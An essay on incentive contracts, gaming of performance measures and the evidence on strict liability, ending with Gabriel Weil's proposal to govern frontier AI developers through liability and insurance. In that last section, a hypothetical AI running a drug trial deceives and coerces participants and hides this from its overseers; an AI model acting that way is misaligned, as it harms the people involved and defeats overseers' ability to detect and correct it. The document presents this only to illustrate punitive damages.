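An employer who can see how hard someone works can pay a fixed wage in return for enough effort. In *Moral hazard and observability*, Holmström (1979) studied the case where the employer cannot see effort. The worker's effort a and chance θ together produce a payoff x(a, θ). The employer sees x but not a, so pay can depend only on x.

In one example, a repairman's effort determines how long a machine runs on average before it breaks down. If the owner could watch him, the best contract would pay a fixed 0.25 for enough effort to keep the machine running for an average of 1 unit of time. When the owner cannot watch, the best contract pays (0.25 + 0.5x)², where x is how long the machine actually ran, and the average running time falls to 0.5. The repairman gets 0.25 if the machine lasts that long, but only 0.0625 if it fails at once, even through bad luck. Making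 his pay depend more on the running time would make him work harder, but he dislikes risk, so the owner would have to pay him more to accept it.

When people are paid by results, the results are useful only as evidence of effort. *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's Nobel lecture (2016), gives the example of a householder who can make a break-in less likely but cannot affect how much the burglars take. The best insurance policy makes the householder pay a fixed sum towards any loss, because the amount stolen gives no further information about the householder's precautions. Strict liability instead charges the injurer for the whole harm, whether or not its size reflects anything the injurer did.

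### One task that counts and one that doesn't

Most jobs involve several tasks, and some are much easier to measure than others. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) begins with the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to drop whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity and clear writing, and thought a fixed salary would be better.

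Suppose one of the haulier's drivers divides the day between deliveries, which the firm can count, and maintaining the lorry, which it cannot check. Each hour of deliveries is worth 20 to the firm. The first hour of maintenance is worth 60, the second 40, and any more is worth nothing. On a fixed wage, the driver will work eight hours and divide them as the firm asks. A bonus of 5 per hour of deliveries is enough to make the driver work ten hours.

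| How the firm pays | Hours of deliveries | Hours of maintenance | Value to the firm before pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 6 | 2 | 220 |
| Bonus for deliveries only | 10 | 0 | 200 |
| Equal bonus for both, if it could measure both | 8 | 2 | 260 |

The delivery bonus makes the driver work longer but leaves the firm worse off, because the driver stops looking after the lorry. If maintenance were worth only half as much, the fixed wage would produce 170 and the bonus would be worth paying. Whether a bonus is worth paying therefore depends on the value of the work it displaces as well as on how accurately the firm can count deliveries. Holmström and Milgrom show that when tasks compete for a worker's attention and an essential one cannot be measured, a fixed wage may be the best contract.

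George Baker analysed a related problem in 1992, in which the measure rewards the wrong things. In Holmström's simple version, the employer values only work on a main task, e₁, but measures e₁ + e₂, where e₂ is effort spent on inflating the figures. Any reward based on this measure also rewards e₂. At the American bank Wells Fargo, managers had daily sales targets, and some opened accounts for customers without telling them. The accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million. It later paid $185 million in penalties, and thousands of employees lost their jobs.

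### Choosing the easy cases

A supplier can also make its results look better by choosing easy cases, which is called cream-skimming. Suppose training raises one applicant's chance of finding a job from 80 to 85 percent and another's from 20 to 45 percent. A training centre that is rewarded for each trainee who finds a job will prefer the first applicant, although training would raise the second applicant's chance by five times as much.

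The best evidence comes from the Job Training Partnership Act, which set up a large American programme for disadvantaged people in 1982. The programme rewarded more than 600 local centres for their trainees' employment and wages, measured when trainees left the programme or 13 weeks later (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2002, *The Performance of Performance Standards*). A successful centre could receive an extra 20 to 30 percent of its budget but could not pay the money to its staff as bonuses.

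These measures recorded how trainees fared, but not how much the training had helped them. An experiment at 16 centres made it possible to compare the two by randomly assigning accepted applicants either to the programme or to a control group that could not join for 18 months. In *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?*, Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011) divided the participants into 43 overlapping groups by characteristics such as age, schooling and welfare receipt. They then compared the gain that the programme had caused in each group with the group's average score on the official measures.

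The measures were a poor guide to which groups gained most from the programme. Among women, each extra dollar in a group's average hourly wage on leaving the programme was associated with an earnings gain about $578 smaller over 18 months, though that estimate is imprecise. A few of the employment measures did better for men, but no single measure explained more than an eighth of the variation in gains for either sex. One reason for the weak link may be that good training encourages people to go on to further study, which lowers their earnings at first. Heckman and colleagues also reviewed six other studies, of which four reached similar conclusions and two had mixed results.

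Cream-skimming seems to have done little to reduce the programme's overall effect. Assuming training didn't change anyone's place in the earnings ranking, women between the 20th and 90th percentiles all gained roughly $800 over 18 months. Choosing the more employable among them would have changed the total gain very little, although it might still have been unfair to the others. Women below the 20th percentile earned nothing with or without training, so concentrating on them would have reduced the total gain.

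It is also unclear how much cream-skimming took place. Barnow and Smith (2004) reviewed the evidence in *Performance Management of U.S. Job Training Programs* and concluded that performance systems had encouraged it without raising the programmes' average impact. But at a centre that kept records on every applicant for two years, caseworkers preferred the least employable applicants. Staff who had chosen to work with poor people may have cared more about need than about the centre's budget.

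In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania gave surgeons a personal stake in their results by publishing death rates for heart bypass operations, adjusted for how ill the patients were. A 2003 study by David Dranove and colleagues compared elderly patients in those states with elderly patients elsewhere, before and after the reporting began. It included everyone who had a heart attack as well as those who had surgery, because surgeons can choose whom to operate on but not who has a heart attack. Operations shifted towards healthier patients, which could have looked like better surgery in a study of surgical patients alone. Sicker patients became more likely to go to hospitals suited to difficult cases, which was an improvement, but overall their health got worse and their care cost more.

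The British government's Work Programme, which began in 2011, paid firms mainly for getting unemployed people into lasting jobs. To prevent cream-skimming, it offered up to about £4,000 for some young jobseekers and nearly £14,000 for some people who had been on sickness benefits. The National Audit Office reported in 2014 that firms had still cut their planned spending on the hardest-to-help people by more than half since bidding for the contracts. The government grouped people for payment mostly by the benefit they claimed, which is a crude guide to how hard it is to find them a job. Even a large payment also gives a firm little reason to spend money on someone who will probably not find work anyway.

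### Moving the date and changing the definition

People can also improve a record by choosing when an event counts. Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke showed in 2004 how this happened at American training centres, which had some freedom over when to report that a trainee had left the programme. A centre could report trainees with jobs straight away and wait up to 90 days for the others to find one. Near the end of the accounting year, a centre that had already met its target could report its remaining unemployed trainees with little to lose, while a centre just short of the target had a reason to delay reporting them. Courty and Marschke also found evidence that this gaming made the training less effective.

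The incentive came partly from targets. Holmström describes a salesperson who gets a bonus for reaching a monthly total. If the total is out of reach or already achieved, the salesperson gains by delaying a sale until the next month. A commission that pays the same for every sale removes this incentive, as long as the rate stays the same from month to month. But it would not stop a centre from waiting for a trainee to find a job, because that delay makes a failure look like a success.

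Hospitals also have some control over how their results are counted. Since October 2012 Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, has cut payments to hospitals when too many patients with certain conditions are readmitted within 30 days of discharge. A hospital can reduce readmissions by treating patients better, but also by treating returning patients in the emergency department or keeping them "under observation", because neither counts as a readmission.

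Two studies published in 2018 differed on whether the programme had led to more deaths. Rishi Wadhera and colleagues examined about 8 million hospital stays between 2005 and 2015. After allowing for earlier trends, they found that deaths within 30 days of discharge rose among patients with heart failure and pneumonia, but not among those with heart attacks. Most of the increase was among patients who had not been readmitted, as one would expect if hospitals were turning sick people away. Rohan Khera and colleagues found that deaths after discharge from heart failure and pneumonia were already rising before the programme, and that the trend did not change when Congress announced it or when the penalties began. Meanwhile, deaths in hospital had fallen.

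The disagreement is partly about when to start counting deaths. If hospitals send very ill patients home sooner, some deaths move from the hospital to the 30 days after discharge without any change in the total. Wadhera's team found no significant increase when they instead counted deaths within 45 days of admission. Neither study had a good control group, because the penalties applied to most American hospitals at once. In 2021 Atul Gupta avoided this problem by comparing hospitals that faced stronger and weaker penalties. He attributed part of the fall in readmissions to better care and part to hospitals becoming less willing to admit returning patients, and did not find that the penalties had raised mortality. It is therefore doubtful that the programme killed people, but the fall in readmissions clearly overstates how much it helped patients.

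### Injuries that nobody reports

When people are paid to reduce harm, the simplest way to improve the record is to leave harm out of it. Suppose each of ten workers will get a bonus of 500 if the crew reports no injuries all year. In December one of them breaks a finger. Reporting it would cost that worker 500 and the other nine a total of 4,500, so the others have a strong reason to ask the worker not to report it. The bonus may also have made the crew more careful in the previous eleven months, but fewer injuries and fewer reports look the same in the record.

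An experience-rated insurance premium, which rises with a firm's past claims, gives the employer a similar choice. The firm saves money by preventing an injury or by persuading the worker not to claim. Terry Thomason and Silvana Pozzebon surveyed firms in Quebec and found that experience rating was associated with both more effort on safety and more aggressive management of claims. Firms that conceal pollution to escape large fines respond to the same kind of incentive.

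Many injuries go unrecorded. In a 2008 study, Tahira Probst and colleagues compared the official injury logs of 38 American construction contractors with medical claims from the same workers. About four fifths of the injuries that belonged in the logs were missing at firms with a poor safety climate, compared with about half at firms with a good one. Comparing the logs alone would therefore make the worse firms look safer than they were. Doctors can come under pressure too, because American employers need not record an injury that requires only first aid. In a survey by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), published in 2009, more than a third of occupational health practitioners said they had been asked to give too little treatment to keep an injury off the record.

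These studies show that underreporting is common, but they don't show that bonuses cause most of it. Workers also leave injuries unreported because they fear losing their jobs or think the injury is trivial. In 2012 the GAO found little research on whether safety bonuses discourage reporting, although experts it consulted thought that bonuses tied to injury rates could.

### Schemes that worked

Paying by results can work well when workers bear the consequences of their own bad work. In the 1990s Safelite, an American company that replaces car windscreens, switched its fitters from hourly wages to a rate for each windscreen. Edward Lazear found that output per worker rose by 44 percent, and that about half of the rise came from the same people fitting more windscreens. Careless fitting was a risk, but customers complained when a badly fitted windscreen leaked or broke, and the company could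 see who had installed it. That fitter had to replace it without extra pay.

One of the better tests of payment by results in social services began in 2010 at Peterborough prison in Britain. Private investors paid for support for men leaving the prison after sentences of less than a year, and the government agreed to repay them if reconvictions fell enough. The results included every man released during the period, whether or not he accepted help, so the charities providing the support gained nothing by working only with promising cases. Independent assessors matched the men with similar prisoners released elsewhere. The first two groups, each of about a thousand men, had 9 percent fewer reconvictions than the comparison group. This exceeded the target of 7.5 percent, so the investors got their money back with a modest return.

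Matching cannot rule out unrecorded differences between the groups, and the result does not show that the form of payment mattered. The same charities might have done as well with an ordinary grant. But the comparison group gave the government a reason to think it was paying for a change. A similar contract in New York, for teenagers held at Rikers Island, ended in 2015 after independent evaluators found no reduction in reoffending. The city did not have to pay for the programme, which was how the contract was meant to work.

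Drug companies have made similar agreements. In 2007 the maker of Velcade, a blood cancer drug, agreed to refund the British health service for patients who did not respond, as measured by the level of a protein in their blood. More recently, the maker of Zynteglo, a gene therapy for a severe inherited anaemia, offered American insurers a refund of up to 80 percent if a patient still needed blood transfusions within two years. A company cannot easily persuade a patient to go without necessary transfusions. Insurers also hardly need a comparison group, because these patients would almost certainly have continued to need transfusions without the therapy.

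In 2025 the US government extended pay-by-results contracts to gene therapies for sickle cell disease that cost more than $2 million per patient. Thirty-three states, Washington, D.C. and Puerto Rico joined a scheme that ties what their public insurance programmes pay to how patients fare. It is too early to know how well the scheme works. The programmes would still pay full price for a therapy that wore off after the contract ended, so these contracts can fail when poor results appear late, just as liability can fail when harm appears late.

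### Three repairs

Risk adjustment is meant to prevent cream-skimming by paying for the difference between a person's actual result and the result expected without help. If officials knew the two applicants' chances of finding a job without training, 80 and 20 percent, the centre would earn five times as much on average by training the one who gains more. But officials can adjust only for what is in the records. If both applicants appear to have a 50 percent chance, a caseworker who meets them can still pick the one who will probably find a job. The American training programme adjusted its targets for trainees' characteristics and local economic conditions, but its measures still predicted gains poorly.

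The adjustment also depends on information that the supplier often provides. Around the time the readmission penalties began, a change in billing systems let American hospitals list more diagnoses for each patient. Christopher Ody and colleagues showed in 2019 that this made patients look sicker on paper, which lowered hospitals' adjusted readmission rates without any change in care. They concluded that earlier studies had overstated the programme's success.

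Independent measurement can prevent falsification. In most states, staff at the training programme telephoned former trainees to collect the figures that determined their centre's reward. Using payroll tax records instead would have removed that conflict of interest. In Atlanta, schools gave the tests that officials used to judge them, and Holmström reports that an investigation found cheating on the 2009 test at 44 of 56 schools. Some teachers had corrected their pupils' answers. Outside examiners could have prevented that, but not the neglect of subjects that the test left out.

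Weaker incentives reduce the temptation to cheat as well as the neglect of unmeasured work. In Holmström's model of a single task, the best share of each extra unit of value to pay the worker is

α = 1/(1 + rσ²c″),

where r is the worker's dislike of risk, σ² is the amount of chance variation in the measure, and c″ is how quickly extra effort becomes more burdensome. If rσ²c″ is 1, the worker should get half of the extra value. If chance variation triples, the share falls to a quarter. Unmeasured tasks and manipulation are further reasons to reduce it. The drawback is that people may work less, as the driver on a fixed wage did.

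Holmström and Milgrom suggest avoiding some of that loss by putting tasks that are easy to measure in one job and the rest in another. The haulier could pay drivers by the delivery and give the maintenance to a mechanic on a fixed wage. This works for maintenance, but the firm cannot assign careful driving to someone else, because it is part of making the delivery.

### What makes a result hard to fake?

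A person who wants a better record will usually choose the cheapest way to get it. Suppose that preventing an injury costs a firm 2,000, persuading an injured worker not to claim costs 100, and each claim raises the firm's premium by 5,000. Either method saves the firm money, but persuading the worker is 1,900 cheaper, and it would still be 1,900 cheaper if the rise in the premium doubled to 10,000. To favour prevention, the insurer or the state has to make concealing an injury more expensive than preventing one, for example by checking claims against hospital records.

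That is most likely when the result matters to someone the supplier doesn't control. The owner of a leaking windscreen will complain, and a patient who needs blood will ask for it. An injured worker also knows the truth but depends on the employer, so the injury log is much easier to falsify.

Even when the records are accurate, a supplier can be paid for results it didn't cause. Tax records may show that someone got a job, but that person might have found it without help. To learn whether the supplier made a difference, the payer needs a comparison group and must count everyone the supplier was supposed to help, not only those it chose. Somebody must decide which people are comparable and when to start counting, so outcome-based contracts still need an evaluator. The evaluator can at least make those choices before the results are known, when neither side can be sure which choice will favour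 it.

Deaths and severe injuries are difficult to hide, which is a reason for sanctions based on harm to rely on them more than on minor injuries. But they are rare at any one firm, and the minor injuries that would reveal more about its safety are the easiest for it to keep off the record.

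## Has strict liability reduced accidents?

When American states began to compensate injured workers regardless of fault, deaths from machinery seem to have fallen while deaths in coal mines rose. Two studies of chemical spills by the same two economists give conflicting evidence on strict liability. The results differ partly because liability affects the behaviour of victims as well as injurers, and partly because it is hard to measure how a change in the law affected the number of accidents.

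### Why the effect is hard to measure

A new liability rule can change how many injuries people report. Suppose a state has 100 injuries a year under negligence, and workers report only half of them because they expect no compensation for the rest. The state adopts strict liability. Injuries fall to 80, but workers now report 90 percent of them to collect compensation. The official count rises from 50 to 72, even though work has become safer. Fishback and Kantor note that workers' compensation led to a huge increase in reports of nonfatal accidents and a much smaller increase in reports of deaths. Studies of the switch therefore count deaths, which are harder to conceal, but deaths would hardly change if the rule prevented only minor injuries.

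States also change their laws in response to accidents. Suppose one state has 100 chemical spills a year and its neighbour has 40. The first state adopts strict liability and its spills fall to 80. Comparing the two states afterwards shows twice as many spills under strict liability. Comparing the first state with its own past shows a fall of a fifth, but that may overstate the law's effect. If the legislature acted after an unusually bad year, spills would probably have fallen anyway.

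*Accidents Waiting to Happen* describes a real case of the same problem. States with high taxes on hazardous waste appeared to attract more of it from elsewhere, which makes no economic sense. When the economist Arik Levinson allowed for the possibility that states had raised their taxes because they were receiving so much waste, he found that the taxes discouraged waste from coming in.

Another difficulty is that reforms usually change several things at once. Fishback and Kantor report that in most states workers' compensation paid about two to eight years' earnings for a death. Under negligence, families had received about one year's earnings, if they received anything. If deaths fell after the switch, the larger payments may have been responsible, and a negligence rule that paid as much might have reduced deaths equally.

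Fishback and Kantor show in *Compensation for Accidents before Workers' Compensation* (2000) that the old system also only loosely followed the negligence rule in textbooks. In Minnesota, families and employers settled 89 percent of fatal cases without going to court. In surveys of accident causes, the share of accidents attributed to the employer's negligence ranged from 0.2 to 47.8 percent.

The most direct test of strict liability would compare it with a negligence rule for the same activity. Studies of pollution laws come closest to this, followed by studies of the switch to workers' compensation. Research on damage caps and no-fault car insurance mostly concerns how much negligent people pay, or whether they pay at all. It can show that liability affects conduct, but not that strict liability prevents more accidents than a negligence rule does.

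### Machines, trains and coal mines

In 1976 the economist James Chelius compared machinery deaths in 26 states between 1900 and 1940. His data came from death certificates, for which the states used the same form and definitions. He left out motor vehicle deaths, and 87 percent of the remaining machinery deaths happened at work. After allowing for each state's safety regulations, he found that workers' compensation reduced the death rate. So did employers' liability laws, which kept the negligence rule but weakened the employer's defences.

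Chelius did not know how many hours people spent near machines, so he had to divide the number of deaths by the size of each state's labour force. A state where factories were replacing farms could therefore have more machinery deaths per worker even if every machine was becoming safer. He tried to correct for this by measuring each state against the national rate, but states mechanised at different speeds. Fishback and Kantor warn that the error in his figures may be larger than the real information in them.

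David Buffum reanalysed the same deaths in 1992, allowing for factors such as the share of workers in unions and in large firms. With Chelius's method, he found the same reduction in deaths. With other reasonable methods, the reduction was smaller and could have been due to chance. When he used the states' own reports of industrial deaths instead of death certificates, workers' compensation appeared to increase deaths, but the states had different reporting rules, which may have changed over time. Workers' compensation probably made machinery somewhat safer, but the evidence is not strong.

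Buffum also found that a 1906 federal law, which weakened two of the defences available to interstate railways, reduced accident rates. Railways still paid only for negligence, so this shows that employers respond to having to pay more often, whether or not liability is strict.

In coal mining, the results were the opposite. Fishback compared death rates in 23 coal states from 1903 to 1930, using federal figures that included the hours and days miners worked. After accounting for state mining regulations, coal prices, the use of cutting machines and strikes, he found that death rates were 20 percent higher under employers' liability laws and 28 percent higher under workers' compensation. The 20 percent increase meant one more death a year for every 965 miners. Buffum built his own sample and found increases of 25 and 19 percent, respectively.

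Death rates rose about as much under employers' liability laws, which still required fault, so removing the fault requirement cannot explain most of the increase. Both reforms made injured miners more likely to receive compensation, and Fishback and Kantor think this led miners to take more risks. Economists call this kind of response to compensation or insurance moral hazard.

Coal companies paid miners by the ton, so a miner lost money whenever he stopped loading to prop up the roof. Suppose that skipping a prop saves him 40 in working time but carries a 2 percent risk of an injury that would cost him 3,000. His expected loss is 60, so he sets the prop. If compensation covers half the loss, his own expected loss falls to 30 and he skips it. The mine owner now expects to pay the other 30, but a supervisor to check the prop would cost 100. The prop is still worth setting, but neither the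 miner nor the owner has a financial reason to make sure it is set.

The prospect of compensation could have led miners to hurry despite the danger, because they were mostly risking injuries they would survive. Only one mining accident in 50 to 100 was fatal, and a roof fall might only bruise a man.

Mine owners did respond to the new laws. Insurers inspected mines or their accident records and charged safer mines less, and companies set up first-aid teams and trained their men. But preventing roof falls required constant attention in scattered underground rooms. A mine supervisor might need a whole day to visit 60 men, while a factory foreman could visit that many in two hours or watch them from a catwalk. Factories could also put guards around blades and gears, which protected even careless workers.

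These differences explain the conflicting results fairly well. Workers' compensation had dropped the defence of contributory negligence, and that defence might have given workers a financial reason to be careful. Where employers could prevent accidents cheaply, their extra care outweighed the decline in workers' care, but in the mines it did not.

Better reporting could also account for some of the increase in coal mining deaths. In an earlier version of his study, from 1987, Fishback found increases of 20 to 23 percent in states with a public insurance fund. The increase was smaller where only private insurers operated, and may have been due to chance. Private insurers may have priced risk better, or public funds may have recorded deaths more fully.

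Fishback and Kantor argue that miners were not worse off, because they chose to trade some safety for higher earnings. That is true only if they judged the risk correctly and imposed none of it on the men working near them.

Modern research shows a similar split between kinds of accident. Most studies find that more generous benefits are associated with more nonfatal injuries, while Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi found that workers' compensation reduces deaths. Workers can exaggerate nonfatal injuries such as sprains, and deaths cost employers much more. These studies mainly test the effect of benefit size, since every state had abandoned negligence for most workplace injuries long before.

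### Chemical spills

Most American states have passed their own clean-up laws for contaminated sites that the federal Superfund programme does not cover. Twenty-seven states had strict liability in 1987 and 40 in 1995, while the others relied on negligence. Researchers can therefore compare the two rules directly, although the comparison can show only what state strict liability added to the federal law.

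In *Strict Liability as a Deterrent in Toxic Waste Management*, Anna Alberini and David Austin (1998) compared spills in states with and without strict liability, using accident reports collected by the Environmental Protection Agency between 1987 and 1995. They counted spills of acids, ammonia, chlorine and industrial solvents at fixed sites such as factories. After allowing for the number of factories and mines, they found that states with strict liability generally had 30 to 70 percent more spills. Once they accounted for which industries each state had, the difference disappeared for solvents but remained for ammonia and chlorine.

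They next analysed the two groups of states separately. They predicted that a state with an average number of large and small factories would have about the same number of acid spills under either rule, 9.5 a year with strict liability and 10.9 with negligence. But the states that had chosen strict liability had more factories, including an average of 5,402 with fewer than 20 employees, compared with 3,792 in the other states. Using the actual numbers of factories, the predictions were 15.6 spills a year for the strict liability states and 11.9 for the others. People in the two groups of states may also have differed in how readily they reported spills of acids and chlorine.

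Alberini and Austin left open the possibility that states had adopted strict liability because they had so many spills. They studied the timing of these laws in *On and Off the Liability Bandwagon* (1997), and in *Accidents Waiting to Happen* they included the decision to adopt strict liability in their analysis. In a 1999 draft of that paper, they counted the people injured in spills because reports often omitted the quantity released. The estimated effect of strict liability depended on how they treated the law.

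| How the analysis treats the law | Injuries under strict liability, compared with negligence |
|---|---|
| As given, comparing states with one another | More than twice as many |
| As given, after removing lasting differences between states | About 40 percent more |
| As a choice that past spills and other conditions help to predict | About half as many |

All three results concern the same kind of injury in the same period, so the sign changed because of the method. Removing lasting differences between states was not enough, because a state may adopt strict liability just when its spills are getting worse. For the last row, Alberini and Austin first estimated how likely each state was to have strict liability in a given year, using its past spills and injuries, its industries, its residents' education and its politics. They used this predicted probability in place of the actual law. States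 with more past spills and injuries were more likely to have strict liability.

The method works only if some of these predictors affect current injuries only through the law. Past spills and injuries clearly do not meet this condition, because a state whose plants leaked last year probably still has dangerous plants. The usual correction for uncertainty in the predictions also failed, and its cruder replacement may make the results look more precise than they are. As a check, Alberini and Austin examined only states with strict liability and found that injuries fell by about 10 percent over five years. But they did not account for nationwide changes from year to year, so the drop could reflect a general improvement in safety.

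The reduction in releases reported in the version published in 2002 therefore depends on the method. According to the abstract of a 2001 draft, the reduction appears only if the analysis models states' adoption of the law. The argument that the earlier comparison was misleading is convincing, since states with more spills did tend to choose strict liability. The size of the reduction is much less certain.

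Small factories are the main exception to the good news. In the 1999 draft, a 1 percent increase in the number of small factories was associated with 1.24 percent more injuries in strict-liability states, while the number of larger factories made no detectable difference there. In negligence states, a 1 percent increase in the number of large factories was associated with 1.73 percent more injuries. This pattern would arise if strict liability made large firms more careful, or if they passed dangerous work to judgment-proof firms. But the share of factories that were small rose only from 67 to 70 percent over the period, so any such work probably went to existing small firms. The data also describe factories rather than companies, and a factory with 15 employees may belong to a very rich company.

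### Old aircraft

American makers of small planes used to face lawsuits over crashes of aircraft they had built decades earlier. In 1994 Congress barred most of these claims once a plane was 18 years old. In a 2012 study, Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok used this age limit to examine what happened when makers were no longer liable for most crashes. They found that planes became less likely to crash after reaching the limit, and that owners and pilots took more care.

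The design is unusually good because owners cannot choose when a plane turns 18, and people have no obvious reason to report crashes differently after that date. The result supports the explanation for the coal mines, since a pilot whose family can no longer sue the manufacturer has more reason to be careful.

But the study doesn't test whether liability leads manufacturers to design safer planes, which is the main purpose of product liability. A manufacturer cannot redesign an 18-year-old plane, so any effect on design would appear in new planes, and comparing old planes before and after they turn 18 cannot reveal it. The study therefore shows that compensation makes some victims less careful, but not whether manufacturers' liability makes flying more dangerous overall.

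There is little evidence on ordinary products. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), Polinsky and Shavell found little sign that lawsuits had made widely sold products safer. They argued that regulation and the fear of losing customers already give manufacturers strong reasons to take care.

### Limits on damages

Many American states have made it harder to sue or reduced what plaintiffs can win. *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths* (Rubin and Shepherd, 2007) compared death rates across states as these reforms took effect, and estimated that the reforms of 1981 to 2000 were associated with 24,000 fewer accidental deaths. Deaths were lower where states capped damages for losses such as pain and suffering, required stronger evidence for punitive damages, limited product liability or restricted the interest that builds up before judgment.

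Rubin and Shepherd suggest that less liability can save lives because many defendants sell protection against accidents. If lawsuits make medicines and safety equipment more expensive, people buy less of them, and if doctors' insurance costs too much, fewer doctors will work in emergency departments. They cite a finding that some reforms increased the growth in the number of emergency physicians by about 11.5 percent. Potential victims may also take more care when they expect less compensation. The figures cannot show which explanation is right.

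The estimate of 24,000 lives looks too precise for evidence of this kind. Rubin and Shepherd left out road deaths because speed limits and insurance laws also affect them. Of the remaining accidental deaths between 1981 and 2002, 22 percent were falls, 17 percent poisonings and 10 percent drownings, while harm from medical care or drugs made up only 6 percent. Few people who fall at home have anyone to sue, so a restriction on interest could prevent such deaths only indirectly, for example by making emergency care easier to find. States also tended to pass reforms around the same time, in response to the rising insurance costs of the mid-1980s, which makes it hard to separate the effects of one reform from those of another.

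One kind of reform increased accidental deaths instead. Normally an injurer owes full damages even if the victim's own insurance has already paid, but some states let courts take the insurance money into account. Deterrence theory predicts the increase, because injurers who pay less have less reason to be careful, while victims still have insurance and so have little extra reason to be careful themselves.

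The theory gives less basis for predicting what happens when states limit joint and several liability. Daniel Carvell, Janet Currie and Bentley MacLeod found in 2012 that deaths from many types of accident fell after states made each party pay only its own share. Suppose a rich manufacturer and a poor contractor together cause $100,000 of harm. Under the old rule, the victim can collect the full sum from the manufacturer. Under the new rule, the manufacturer can cut its bill to $40,000 by showing that the contractor was 60 percent responsible. The contractor is then more likely to end up in court, which gives it a reason to be careful. This is a plausible explanation for the fall in deaths, but states often passed these reforms together with others, which may also have contributed.

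More recent research on doctors, who are liable only for negligence, has had mixed results. A 2020 review by Michelle Mello and colleagues found that most studies showed no link between the risk of being sued and the quality of care. In 2022 Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black reported that preventable injuries in hospitals became more common after several states capped malpractice damages. Their finding is some evidence against the idea that limiting damages makes people safer, at least for patients already in hospital.

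### Taking liability away from drivers

Some American states introduced no-fault car insurance from the 1970s onwards. Under these laws, injured people claim first from their own insurer and can sue a careless driver only for serious injuries. The laws therefore reduced drivers' liability for ordinary negligence, whereas a move to strict liability would have expanded their liability.

Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia compared states over nearly three decades and concluded in 2004 that limiting drivers' liability through no-fault insurance had increased road deaths. But a 2001 study by David Loughran of RAND found no clear effect on accidents. States that chose no-fault insurance may also have differed from the others in ways that are hard to measure, such as how strictly they enforced their traffic laws.

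If Cohen and Dehejia are right, reducing liability increased road deaths, whereas Rubin and Shepherd associate most limits on liability with fewer deaths elsewhere. Both findings could be true. A careless driver endangers strangers and sells them nothing, so reducing his liability does not make any safety product cheaper. Much the same is true of a haulier. But ambulance services and vaccine manufacturers provide things that save lives, so making them pay for more of the harm they cause could increase deaths if people then got less of what they provide.

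### How much deterrence do reviewers see?

Schwartz (1994), in *Reality in the Economic Analysis of Tort Law*, rejects the strong claim that liability deters as thoroughly as economic models imply, but accepts the moderate claim that it deters to a useful degree. Don Dewees and Michael Trebilcock reached a similar view in their 1992 review, finding that deterrence was fairly strong for some kinds of accident and weak for others.

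Critics of the strong claim point out that people often have other reasons to take care, such as conscience, regulation and fear for their own safety. They may not know the law, or may cause accidents through a moment's inattention that no penalty could prevent. Insurance also weakens the threat of liability. Schwartz replies that each objection applies only in some settings. A speeding driver risks his own life, but the designer of a defective product does not. Most homeowners' premiums do not depend on their past claims, while large manufacturers such as Ford often paid claims themselves instead of buying liability insurance. Liability should therefore influence large organisations more than individuals, especially since large organisations can afford to find out what the law requires.

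He concludes that economists should spend less effort perfecting liability rules, because the law affects behaviour too imprecisely for small refinements to matter. This is a problem for the argument that strict liability encourages precautions that courts cannot see. In the models, that benefit is added to what negligence already achieves, so it may be real but too small to detect in state accident figures. None of the studies measured such precautions.

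The table lists the main studies, beginning with those that test strict liability most directly.

| Setting | Legal change | Design | Effect | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical spills, 1987–1995 | Strict liability instead of negligence for clean-up | Comparison of states, with adoption of the law modelled | Fewer and less severe releases | Past spills help to predict both the law and later spills |
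| Machinery deaths, 26 states, 1900–1940 | Workers' compensation instead of negligence | Comparison of states over time | Fewer deaths, but no clear effect with some methods | Poor data on exposure to machines |
| Coal mines, 23 states, 1903–1930 | Workers' compensation instead of negligence | Comparison of states over time, with data on hours worked | 19 to 28 percent more deaths | Reporting may have improved |
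| Small aircraft, after 1994 | Makers' liability ends when a plane turns 18 | Planes before and after that age | Fewer accidents | Says nothing about the design of new planes |
| Accidental deaths except on roads, 1981–2000 | Caps on damages and other limits | Comparison of states over time | About 24,000 fewer deaths | Many of these deaths would never lead to a lawsuit |
| Accidental deaths of many types | Each party pays only its own share | Comparison of states over time | Fewer deaths | States passed other reforms too |
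| Road deaths, from the 1970s | No-fault insurance limits lawsuits | Comparison of states over time | More deaths | Another study found no clear effect |

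## Could liability for harm make AI developers more careful?

If Schwartz is right that liability influences large organisations more than individuals, it should influence the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. They also know more about their systems than any court or regulator. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, argues that liability should be the main way to govern frontier AI. But some of the harms he wants to prevent are too large for anyone to pay for, so his proposal goes beyond ordinary strict liability.

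### Weil's proposal

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil would begin by making developers strictly liable. Negligence courts rarely judge whether a car trip was worth making, and Weil expects them to treat AI the same way. They would ask whether a developer had run the usual safety tests, but probably not whether it should have released a system that nobody fully understands. If the developer ran those tests and somebody still tricked the system into helping with a huge fraud, the developer would probably owe nothing under negligence.

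Under strict liability, a developer would owe damages for harm its system caused even if it had taken reasonable care. This gives it a reason to look for safety methods that are not yet standard, or to delay a release until better ones exist. Weil proposes that courts treat training and releasing frontier systems as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting, although the requirement that such activities be uncommon could become an obstacle.

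*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes requiring developers to carry insurance, with the amount of cover rising with a system's dangerous capabilities. A developer that could neither find an affordable policy nor raise enough capital to cover the risk itself could not release the system. The insurer would judge the risk more cautiously than the developer, and the premium would make the developer pay for that risk straight away. Weil concedes that the requirement is partly regulation, since somebody has to estimate how much harm each system could do before it has done any.

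Insurance also has limits. Gabriel Weil says in an AXRP podcast interview, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, that the largest policies now cover about $10 billion. A disaster that did more damage than that would bankrupt the developer, and an extreme one might leave no courts to award damages. Weil would therefore make developers pay earlier, through punitive damages, when a system causes a smaller harm in a way that suggests it could have caused a catastrophe.

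In his example, an AI system running a drug trial cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its overseers. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion. Divided among the hundred participants, that gives each of them $20 million on top of compensation.

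### Working out an award

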